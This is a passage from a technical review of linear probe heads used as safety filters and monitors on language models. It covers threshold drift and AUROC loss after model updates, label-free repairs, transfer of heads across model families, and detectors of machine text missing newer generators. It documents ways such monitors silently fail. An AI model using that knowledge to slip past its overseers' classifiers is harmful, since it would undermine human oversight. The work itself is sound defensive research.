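Tsatsos's updates were far heavier than Duan's small adapters but did less damage, partly because of the choice of dataset. Tsatsos trained every head on XSTest. Duan's most stable heads were also trained on XSTest and lost a median of only 0.005, so the two studies largely agree on the data they share.

But XSTest heads are not always stable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites an experiment by Bakker and Louizos that also used XSTest. Ordinary heads on two Qwen2.5 models lost 5 to 10 percentage points on average across layers after the models were LoRA-trained on 256 or 512 examples of refusals.

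The choice of layer is a weaker explanation. Duan's figures pool six fixed layers, some early, while Tsatsos picked the best layer using the training prompts. But Tsatsos also tested a simpler head at every layer of every model, and the largest loss was 0.030.

Pooling may matter more. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. Duan used the final token of a prompt in chat format, from which the model generates its answer, so training on new answers could well change the hidden state there most. In 12 of Duan's tests, heads that used the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for heads that used the prompt. Shire and Kim averaged over all tokens, and their frozen heads lost a median of only 0.009 after LoRA training. But they tested a different model on different data, and they say they can't explain why their heads lost less than those in the other two LoRA experiments.

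The starting models also differed. Tsatsos moved heads from base models to successors that separated the classes better, which offset some of the turn. Duan started from finished chat models, where a small adapter has less to add. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes, and a developer can't assume from Tsatsos's results that a frozen head will still work after fine-tuning.

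### Threshold drift

Shire and Kim tested whether a head still flags the intended share of harmless prompts after its model is updated. They trained regularised linear heads on 3,200 prompts each, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with another public version without changing the head or threshold. They tested 16 updates to models of up to nine billion parameters, using two data sets for two of the updates, which gave 18 comparisons.

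The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven. The table shows some of these comparisons. The first four rows use prompts from Aegis 2.0, and the last three use prompts from WildGuardMix.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
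| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second chat stage | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

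In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier is slightly higher than the ratio of these numbers because Shire and Kim averaged it over 1,000 random splits of the data.) The head also caught twice as many harmful prompts, as it would with a lower threshold. The change in the last row is more dangerous for a safety filter, because the head missed far more harmful prompts after the update and produced no extra false alarms that might have alerted anyone. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 comparisons. Every head would have passed under Duan's criteria, which count a drop of 0.05 or a final value below 0.70 as a failure.

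Performance fell most on harmless prompts that sound harmful. After the Mistral update in the first row, a head at layer 16 flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. The scores from Tsatsos's heads also shifted, even though their AUROC held up. At the default threshold of 50% predicted probability of harm, these heads flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

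Eight of the ten increases came from updates that started from a base model and used raw text on both sides. The other group consisted mostly of updates from one chat model to another, and the rate doubled in only two of its nine comparisons, both of which also changed the formatting around the prompt. Shire and Kim don't conclude that updates to chat models are safer, because the two groups differed in format as well as in the kind of update.

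The stricter the threshold, the larger the factor by which a given shift in scores changes the false-positive rate. The table shows the false-positive rate after the scores of harmless texts, assumed to be Gaussian, shift by a given number of standard deviations.

| Shift | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| 1.0 | 9.2% | 25.9% |
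| 1.3 | 15.2% | 36.5% |

A shift of 1.3 multiplies the false alarm rate by 15 at the stricter threshold and by 7 at the looser one. For the largest increase, Shire and Kim measured factors of 17.4 and 5.2. The looser threshold still adds more false alarms in absolute terms.

Updates also change how widely the scores spread. Suppose that the scores of harmless texts have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Shire and Kim moved each old score x to

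μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the moved scores reached the old threshold. If the mean rises by one old standard deviation and the spread grows by 20%, the threshold lies (2.33 − 1)/1.2 = 1.11 new standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate is about 13% instead of 9%. The calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 46 when they ignored the spread. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, it succeeded in 17, compared with nine. It requires the new model's scores, so it explains the change but can't forecast it.

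The content of the fine-tuning data also affects how well thresholds carry over. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) and on answers rated for safety (PKU-SafeRLHF). After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. Longer training didn't raise these rates further.

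The direction in which the hidden states moved may explain this. At layer 12, the average hidden state of harmless prompts moved by 29 units with Alpaca and 51 with PKU-SafeRLHF, where a unit is one standard deviation of an entry. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the head's weights, with cosines of −0.001 and 0.041. Even so, the PKU-SafeRLHF movement was 2.1 units along the weights (51 × 0.041), while the Alpaca movement was almost zero. If the entries varied independently, 2.1 units would shift the score by 2.1 standard deviations. Real entries are correlated, so the actual shift could be quite different. The evidence is also limited to one training run per adapter.

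### Which stage of post-training causes the change

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on answers ranked by people or models, and often a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or desirable output. Most of the change that affects a linear head seems to happen in the supervised stage.

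The OLMo models are useful here because their developers publish a version from each training stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of heads that detect whether a model recognises a test. For OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the directions after supervised, preference and reasoning training were less than 4° apart (cosines of at least 0.998). They were about 44° and 34° from the base model's direction (cosines of 0.72 and 0.83).

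Shire and Kim's thresholds followed the same pattern. For OLMo-2-7B, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 5.9 in the supervised stage and stayed within 6% of its previous value in each of the next two stages. Part of the first jump may be due to the switch from raw text to chat format. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, one for each base model. Their hidden states were almost unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, so a frozen head's AUROC moved by no more than 0.002.

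The updated model's hidden states still contain the signal. On OLMo-3, Wu and Wei found that newly trained heads had lower error on every post-trained version than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the accuracy of newly trained probes on OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

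Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous submissions, both still under review, that tested frozen heads across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B. *Fighting the drift* compared them with heads retrained at each stage and found that most of the gap between the two had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. *The base case* used thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. It found that the ranking held up but the false-positive rate drifted, and that the rate changed less when an already post-trained model was updated than when the base model was. A developer who can choose when to train a head would therefore do well to wait until after supervised fine-tuning.

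### Repairs that need no new labels

A developer can correct the threshold by keeping the harmless prompts used to set it, running them through the updated model, and choosing a new threshold from their scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the new threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

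These are averages, and a single reset is less exact. If the prompts are a random sample of harmless traffic, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores gives a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 100 prompts and a target of 5%, the range is about 1.6% to 9.9%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates (2026)* reports rates of 4% to 9% on new prompts after a reset of this size. The prompts must also resemble the real traffic. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* found that the rate stayed off target when the harmless texts came from a different population.

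A reset doesn't always bring back the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest increase, the head caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it caught 79.1%, but that rate depended on flagging 15% of harmless prompts. After the reset it caught 35.1%. In most of the other comparisons, detection after the reset was close to its earlier level or higher.

Using live traffic instead of stored harmless prompts is risky. Shire and Kim's heads first standardise each entry of the hidden state with the mean and standard deviation of the training prompts, half of which were harmful. When they recomputed these statistics on traffic with only 1% harmful prompts, the false-positive rate rose to 5 to 24 times its target. The average of this traffic is close to the average harmless prompt, so recomputing the statistics moves harmless prompts to where the midpoint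 between the classes used to be.

If the class direction has turned, a new threshold can't restore the ranking. Duan instead realigned the hidden states. The developer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and looks for a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h for each text. The frozen head then computes

w · (Ah′) + b

This equals (Aᵀw) · h′ + b, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Realignment therefore gives the developer a new linear head without requiring labels. At Qwen2.5-7B's width of 3,584, A has 12.8 million entries, and fitting them reliably requires adding a penalty or restricting A, for example to pure rotations.

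Duan tried realignment in 216 tests. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment succeeded in all of them. Success required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but typical results were much better. Heads for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Heads for harmful prompts ended slightly above their original level. The heads got worse when Duan paired the hidden states of different texts or used a random rotation, so the improvement came from matching the two models text by text. *Fighting the drift* reports less positive results. Realignment closed much of the gap, but it could stop short of a retrained head's performance or even do worse than the frozen head.

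Realignment also doesn't reliably correct the threshold. Shire and Kim tested it in 27 cases, including their own fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a penalised matrix, and in 13 with a pure rotation. The penalised matrix may miss the target because it pulls predictions towards the average, which narrows the spread of the scores. Developers should therefore reset the threshold after realigning a head.

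A developer who still has the original labelled texts can take the simpler option of retraining the head. Labels that describe the text itself, such as whether a prompt is harmful, remain valid after an update, so only the hidden states have to be recomputed. In Tsatsos's experiments, heads retrained on the same 450 prompts had higher AUROCs than the frozen heads on all eight successor models, by 0.006 to 0.033. The old labels are not enough when they describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer was true, because the updated model may answer differently.

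## Carrying a trained head over to a different model

An old head usually runs on an updated version of the same model, because the hidden states keep their width. A different model family often has hidden states of a different width, so the head can't run on it. If the widths happen to match, the head runs but its scores are meaningless. Two workarounds need no labels for the new model. One fits a linear map between the two models' hidden states, and the other replaces each hidden state with a list of its distances to example texts. Both have transferred some heads with almost no loss of AUROC, but neither works for every model and task.

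### Why the old weights don't fit

A head for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it can't score a hidden state with 5,120 entries. Equal widths don't solve the problem, because what each entry means depends on the training run. Rotating all of a model's hidden states and adjusting the weight matrices that read and write them to match would leave its output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same coordinates.

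Suppose the new model's hidden states are the old model's, rotated by a random matrix Q, so that h′ = Qh. Changing the head's weights from w to Qw would keep its scores the same, because (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. The cosine between w and Qw is typically about 1/√d in absolute value. At d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or an angle of about 89° if the cosine is positive. By the earlier formula for a turned class direction, a head with an AUROC of 0.99 would drop to about 0.51 if its weights were left at w, or to 0.49 if the cosine is negative.

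Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They trained heads on multiple-choice questions and copied them between the models in both directions. The average AUROC was 0.48, compared with about 0.97 for heads used on the model they were trained on. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, a much wider spread than the rotation example suggests. This can happen when a class difference accounts for much of the variance in the hidden states, because even random weights then pick up some of that difference, with a random sign.

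A rotation leaves all angles and distances between hidden states unchanged, so the same texts can be close together in two models even though the head needs different weights for each. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts this kind of similarity between models. As Bakker and Louizos summarise it, models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, with similar patterns of similarity and difference between examples. If this is right, the new model's hidden states contain the information the head uses, and the developer only has to convert between the two models' coordinates.

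### Fitting a linear map between two models

The realignment used after model updates also works between different models, but the matrix A no longer has to be square. If multiplying the new model's hidden states by A and adding an offset c closely approximates the old model's hidden states, a head with weights w and offset b carries over as one with weights Aᵀw and offset w · c + b.

For example, take a source model of width 2 and a target model of width 3. Let the rows of A be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and let c = (0.5, 0), w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The new weights are (2, −1, 5) and the new offset is 0. For the hidden state (1, 2, 0.5), the map gives (2.5, 1.5), which the old head scores as 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. The new head, applied directly to the hidden state, also gives 2 − 2 + 2.5 = 2.5.

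Carrying a head from a source model to a target model requires a map from the target's hidden states to the source's. Multiplying the head's weight vector w by a source-to-target matrix instead gives the same weights if the map is a pure rotation, but not in general.

The map A has about 21 million entries if the two models have widths of 4,096 and 5,120. Fitting it requires no labels, though, and a single long text supplies thousands of pairs of hidden states. A separate regression predicts each entry of the source hidden state. If the target is the wider model, each regression has 5,120 weights and an offset, so tens of thousands of text positions can be enough.

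A developer with only one head doesn't need the full matrix A. If A is fitted by least squares, with or without a penalty on its squared entries, then Aᵀw equals the weights from regressing the old head's scores directly on the new model's hidden states. The developer can therefore score ordinary text with the old head and fit the new head to those scores, which means fitting 5,121 numbers instead of 21 million. The full matrix is worth fitting when there are many heads to move.

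In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the hidden states of smaller and larger models from the same family. The pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, two sizes of GPT-2, and Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They trained the maps in both directions at once on web text, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. On eight two-class tasks, they trained heads on the smaller Pythia model and applied them to mapped hidden states from the larger one. The average accuracy was similar to that of heads trained directly on the larger model. Training the maps took about 1% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder on the larger model, not counting the computation for running the two language models.

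Both models are tiny by current standards, and they share a tokeniser and training data, which makes their hidden states easier to match. The maps also lose information. Chen and colleagues measured this by inserting mapped hidden states into the receiving model and checking how well it still predicted the next token.

| Pair | Increase in loss, larger to smaller | Increase in loss, smaller to larger |
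|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 9% | 11% |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 8% | 39% |

Using a small model's head on a larger model requires a map from the larger model's hidden states to the smaller model's. In all three pairs, this map lost less than the reverse map, so moving a head to a larger model may be easier than moving it to a smaller one. A lossy map can also be good enough, because it only has to preserve the one direction in hidden-state space that the head uses.

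Some directions transfer much better than others. Chen and colleagues mapped steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states, from the 9B Gemma model to the 2B one. A mapped vector for German made the smaller model answer in German 79% of the time, compared with 81% for a vector computed on that model. For Latvian, the figures were 0% and 50%. Vectors for languages more common on the web generally transferred better. This suggests that a map fitted on general web text can miss distinctions that are rare in it, although the experiment tested steering rather than classification. Vectors taken from the last token of a chat prompt also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their training text contained no chat formatting, so a developer whose head reads that token should include chat prompts when fitting the map.

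### One shared space for many models

Separate maps become impractical as models accumulate, since ten models would need 90 maps to cover every pair in both directions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects each model to a shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small neural networks.

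Kim and colleagues first trained this interface on four source models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B), using 1.42 million positions in unlabelled text. Because tokenisers split text differently, they used only positions where a token ended in all four models. The training had three aims: mapping a model's hidden state into the shared space and back should preserve it, the other models' hidden states should be recoverable from its shared representation, and the same text should map to nearly the same point whichever model processed it.

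They then froze the interface and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two adapters (about 25 million weights) on 100,000 unlabelled positions. About 10,000 would have been nearly enough. With that many, the shared vector from another model that was nearest to OLMo's vector for a text came from the same text 99.6% of the time.

To test the interface, Kim and colleagues trained one head per property on shared vectors from the four source models, using 200 labelled texts for each. They then applied the same heads to OLMo without adjustment. The table gives AUROC for the four hardest properties and the average of all nine.

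| Property | Shared head, source models | Separate heads, source models | Shared head, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.943–0.964 | 0.933–0.980 | 0.970 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.856–0.959 | 0.867–0.938 | 0.968 |
| Anger or joy | 0.807–0.888 | 0.806–0.884 | 0.863 |
| Ambiguous or clear question in a bias test | 0.956–0.988 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.853 |
| Average of all nine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.959 |

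On the source models, one shared head did as well as four separate ones. The average for OLMo is almost as high, but its score on the bias questions is 0.10 below that of the worst source model. The average also includes five properties on which every head scored at least 0.98. For four of those, such as mathematics and toxicity, the positive and negative examples came from different data sets, so a head could score well by recognising the data set. Kim and colleagues give no results for heads trained on OLMo, so it is unclear how much the transfer lowered the scores.

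Kim and colleagues' results also apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. They fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, then checked how often the hidden state closest to a mapped one, among those of 4,096 texts, came from the same text. Four candidates scored at least 98.6%. The study left out the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which scored at most 4.7%. A developer can run this test without labels before building an interface, but the failure rate counts against the idea that models converge in general.

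Wide models may also lose information when their hidden states are mapped into the shared space. After a round trip through that space, the hidden states of the four source models kept at least 98% of their variance, while those of OLMo, with 4,096 entries, kept 73%. Those of Qwen3-14B, which Kim and colleagues added later, have 5,120 entries and kept 59%. The loss could hurt a given head if its signal lies in the missing part.

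### Describing texts by their distance to examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angle between its hidden state and that of each anchor:

angle = arccos(h · a / (|h| |a|))

Suppose there are two anchors, a spam message and a legitimate one. In a source model of width 2, their hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new message has the hidden state (3, 4). Its cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, so the angles are 53° and 37°. In a target model of width 3, the anchors have the hidden states (0, 0, 2) and (5, 0, 0), and the new message has (8, 0, 6). The cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8, so the angles are the same. A head that weights the two angles by −1 and +1 therefore gives the message a spam score of −16 in both models.

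In real models the angles match only approximately. Rotating or lengthening all the hidden states doesn't change the angles, but stretching some directions more than others does. The anchor method can't correct for uneven stretching as a linear map can, so it depends more on the two models having similar geometry.

Bakker and Louizos join the hidden states from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so that they don't need to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 131,072 entries. The head's input is only 300 angles, or 600 in the safety tests, regardless of the model's width. When tested on the model it was trained on, this kind of head was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

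Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task. In the first, a head uses the hidden states just before the model answers a question to predict which of two answers is correct. In the second, it predicts whether a separate safety model would label the model's reply unsafe. In the third, it uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to a math problem to predict whether the final answer will be right. The table gives the average AUROC. For the last column, they picked the source head that did best on the other source models, which requires labels for those models but not for the target.

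| Task | Ordinary head, same model | Anchored head, same model | Anchored head, moved | Moved, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answer | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, correct answer | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, correct answer | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe reply | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe reply | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
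| MATH-500, correct solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Moving a head to a different model barely lowered AUROC on MMLU and SciQ but lowered it by 0.17 on TruthfulQA. Most of that drop came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B, where heads from other models averaged 0.46 even though a head trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B also had the lowest accuracy on the questions, at 56%. Across all 36 combinations of target model and question set, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC of heads moved to it.

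A plausible explanation is that the moved heads mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose. Heads trained to predict that choice transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The choice is a good indicator of the truth on SciQ, where the models were right 96% of the time, but not for a model that is right 56% of the time. The high figures for MMLU and SciQ may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem of how well other classifiers transfer.

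The same explanation would fit the results of a test on three Llama models of different sizes. On a broader set of MMLU questions, a head moved from the 1B model to the 70B model reached 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a head trained on the 70B model. A head moved from the 70B model to the 1B model reached 0.505, but even a head trained on the 1B model reached only 0.682.

### Failures on new model families

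Bakker and Louizos then moved heads to three models outside the original groups. Answer prediction transferred well, averaging 0.90 to 0.94. Detection of unsafe replies on Toxic-chat was less consistent. It reached 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, close to the 0.896 of a head trained on that model, but only 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B, where a newly trained head reached 0.869. The BeaverTails results are too noisy to interpret because only 1% to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe, or two to ten positive examples in a test set of 200.

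Transfer failed most clearly on mathematics, where heads trained on other models had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a head trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. So the model does represent whether its solution is going well, but it does so differently from the other models. GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture-of-experts model in this test, and Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether that was the cause.

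AUROC also understates how much detection drops for a monitor with a strict threshold when its head is moved to a different model. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe replies, anchored heads caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies on their own model, but 55% on a different model and 64% with the best source. These figures assume a threshold set precisely for the new model, so a developer would have to reset it after the move.

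Anchors can also help with model updates. In Bakker and Louizos's experiment with refusal training, anchored heads that combined six layers kept more of their AUROC than ordinary heads and were more robust to quantisation. Anchored heads that used a single layer were less robust than the combined ones.

Bakker and Louizos also tested the convergence hypothesis more directly and found that models share some structure, but far from all of it. They shuffled 600 anchors in one model and tried to match them to the anchors in another, using only the distances among the anchors in each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random guessing. On Toxic-chat, the rate was 47% for models of the same family but only 5% across families.

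A head may still transfer between models that fail the compatibility test of Kim and colleagues. Mistral-7B failed that test, yet anchored heads moved between it and Llama-3.1-8B with an average AUROC of 0.94 on the multiple-choice tasks. The two experiments used different Llama models, but the compatibility test is also stricter, because finding one exact text among 4,096 requires much closer agreement between models than separating two classes.

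### Costs compared with retraining

The obvious alternative is to retrain the head on the old labelled texts. Although their other requirements differ, all of these approaches need the new model's hidden states, both during setup and whenever the classifier runs. The developer must therefore have the model's weights or a provider that exposes the hidden states.

| Approach | Access to the old model | What to run through the new model | New labels |
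|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | none | the labelled texts | only if labels depend on the model's output |
| Linear map | weights, or stored hidden states | tens of thousands of text positions or more | none |
| Shared interface | weights of the source models, or stored shared vectors | 10,000 to 100,000 text positions | none |
| Anchors | none once the head is trained | 300 to 600 anchor texts | none |

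If the old labels are still valid, a developer who has kept the training data gains little from any transfer method. Running 600 labelled texts through the new model takes about as much compute as running 600 anchors, and in the safety tests the anchors were the training prompts. Retraining also gave an equal or higher AUROC in nearly every comparison.

Transfer is more useful when the labelled texts are gone or private, or when the labels describe the model's own behaviour. To retrain the mathematics head, for instance, a developer would need to generate thousands of solutions with the new model and grade them. An organisation that never sees the new model could also supply an anchored head, but it would have to share the anchor texts too, which may be a problem if they are confidential.

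A mapped linear head is still a single weight vector, so it takes the same compute to run as the original, while the shared interface has to run its encoder on every hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing one token with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications, roughly 0.5% of what the model uses to process the token.

Every transfer method still needs some labels, because the developer has to check whether the moved head works. Bakker and Louizos tried to predict transfer performance without labels, using how well the anchors' distances agreed between two models, but the rank correlation was only 0.15 to 0.27. Without labelled solutions from GPT-OSS, nobody would have noticed that the mathematics head did no better than chance. A test set of one or two hundred examples would reveal such a failure, and on many tasks that is also enough to train a new head.

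## Unchanged classifiers judging text written by newer models

A classifier can become less accurate even if its backbone and head stay the same. It still gives any particular text the same score, but people may start submitting text from language models that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. This affects detectors of machine-written text and reward models that score a newer model's answers. In recent tests, detectors stayed accurate on most new generators but missed nearly all the text from a few. Retraining on text from the new generator usually restores much of the lost accuracy, while switching to another type of classifier often doesn't help.

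### Why a good boundary can miss newer text

Suppose hidden states have two entries, human texts lie around (0, 0), and an older model's texts lie around (4, 4). A head with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly, and so does a head with weights (0, 1) and the same threshold. Both heads do equally well on the training data, so those data can't be used to choose between them. If a newer model's texts lie around (0, 4), the first head gives them a score of 0, the same as human texts, while the second still gives them a 4. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, make the general point that many classifiers may separate human text perfectly from known machine text, but not all of them also separate it from the text of newer models.

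A newer model may also write text unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier's scores on that text can even be reversed. In tests reported in *WaveDetect* (2026), a detector built on the encoder model RoBERTa had a mean AUROC of 0.31 on versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, meaning it usually rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text.

A classifier that still partly separates human from machine text can miss most machine text at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of human and machine texts are Gaussian with equal spread, and the older model's average lies 4.5 standard deviations above the human average. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts then catches 98% of the older model's texts. If a newer model's average is only 1.5 standard deviations above the human average, the same threshold catches 20% of its texts, although the AUROC is still 0.86.

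Switching to a new generator doesn't change the detector's scores for human texts, although updating the backbone can. The false-positive rate therefore stays at 1%, and a developer who monitors only that rate won't notice that the detector is missing texts from the newer model. Resetting the threshold doesn't fix this, because to catch 98% of the newer model's texts, the detector would have to flag about 75% of human texts.

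### Detectors and successive model releases

In 2019, OpenAI released a detector trained on GPT-2 output, consisting of a RoBERTa encoder with a classification head. According to *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), it was highly accurate on similar text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested it on scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 newer model versions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts, it caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites, fewer than the 1% that random flagging at the same rate would catch. Its median AUROC was 0.55. Some of this loss may come from the change in subject and writing task, since the detector had not been trained on rewritten scientific abstracts.

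Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment avoids this complication by keeping the subject matter fixed. They had every version rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts, published between 2009 and 2018. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the versions between June 2023 and August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base detectors on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each. The table shows the share of rewrites these detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

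| Rewrites used for training | Rewrites used for testing | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version's own | All 23 versions, median | 99.9% |
| The same company's earlier versions | 18 versions, median | 95.4% |
| The same company's earlier versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| The same company's earlier versions | Muse-Glimmer (Meta, 2026) | 3.8% |
| GPT-4's only | GPT-5 and each later OpenAI version | at most 0.6% |
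| Qwen2.5's only | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| Those of one GPT-5.6 version only | GPT-4 | at most 0.2% |

Detectors kept working through most model releases and failed badly at two, rather than declining steadily as their training data aged. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models failed just as badly on GPT-4 (last row), so newer text isn't simply harder to detect.

The results at other thresholds suggest that the classes had moved closer together. Under the Gaussian assumption, catching 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites implies their average score was only 0.55 standard deviations above the human average. The detector should then catch about 14% at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is what Nakajima and Mizuno measured. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a separation of 1.7 standard deviations and predicts 52%, close to the measured 58%.

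The classifiers tended to catch a smaller share of rewrites when word frequencies differed more between versions. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. Across 253 pairs of versions, the divergence had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the share of rewrites caught. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their closest predecessors. A developer can calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's rewrites and use it as an early warning, though the correlation doesn't prove that differences in vocabulary cause the failures.

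Commercial detectors can be just as uneven. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram, a detector trained on millions of texts, labelled only one of 5,000 human abstracts as machine-written. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its miss rate was not significantly related to the models' release dates. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram was nearly perfect on older models but flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's output after that model's release.

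Other benchmarks show smaller losses or none. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no decline in F1 for newer generators. One detector's F1 rose by 0.109 for each year later a generator was released, probably because the training set included few texts from the small, older models. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on text from five open models that were not in its training data. All five were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

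*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.986 on familiar sources and 0.943 on text about new subjects from an unfamiliar generator, GPT-4. Under the Gaussian assumption, that drop would cut the share of machine-generated text caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 78% to 46%.

Changes in human writing cause errors too, in this case false alarms. Ren and colleagues applied a word-frequency method trained on abstracts from 2010 to abstracts from 2020. It estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences, though almost none of the abstracts could have been machine-written. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors can confidently label human text from an unfamiliar domain as machine-written. In *Detecting the Machine*, the AUROC of a detector built on another encoder, DeBERTa,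 fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 when the answers came from a different collection, regardless of which model had written them.

### Adding text from the new generator

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested how much a small amount of new data helps. They removed proofs and prose from mathematical papers and had 15 language models write the missing passages from the rest of each paper. To build their detectors, they put a linear head on the last token's hidden state in Qwen3.5-27B and fine-tuned the backbone with LoRA. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out while they were preparing the paper, so they tested the finished detectors on both.

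They then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, and retrained. The table shows the percentage of machine-written passages caught, with thresholds that flag 0.005% of human passages. The second column is the average for five leading models whose text was already in the training data.

| Input | Familiar models | GPT-6 Astra, before → after | Claude Opus 5.5, before → after |
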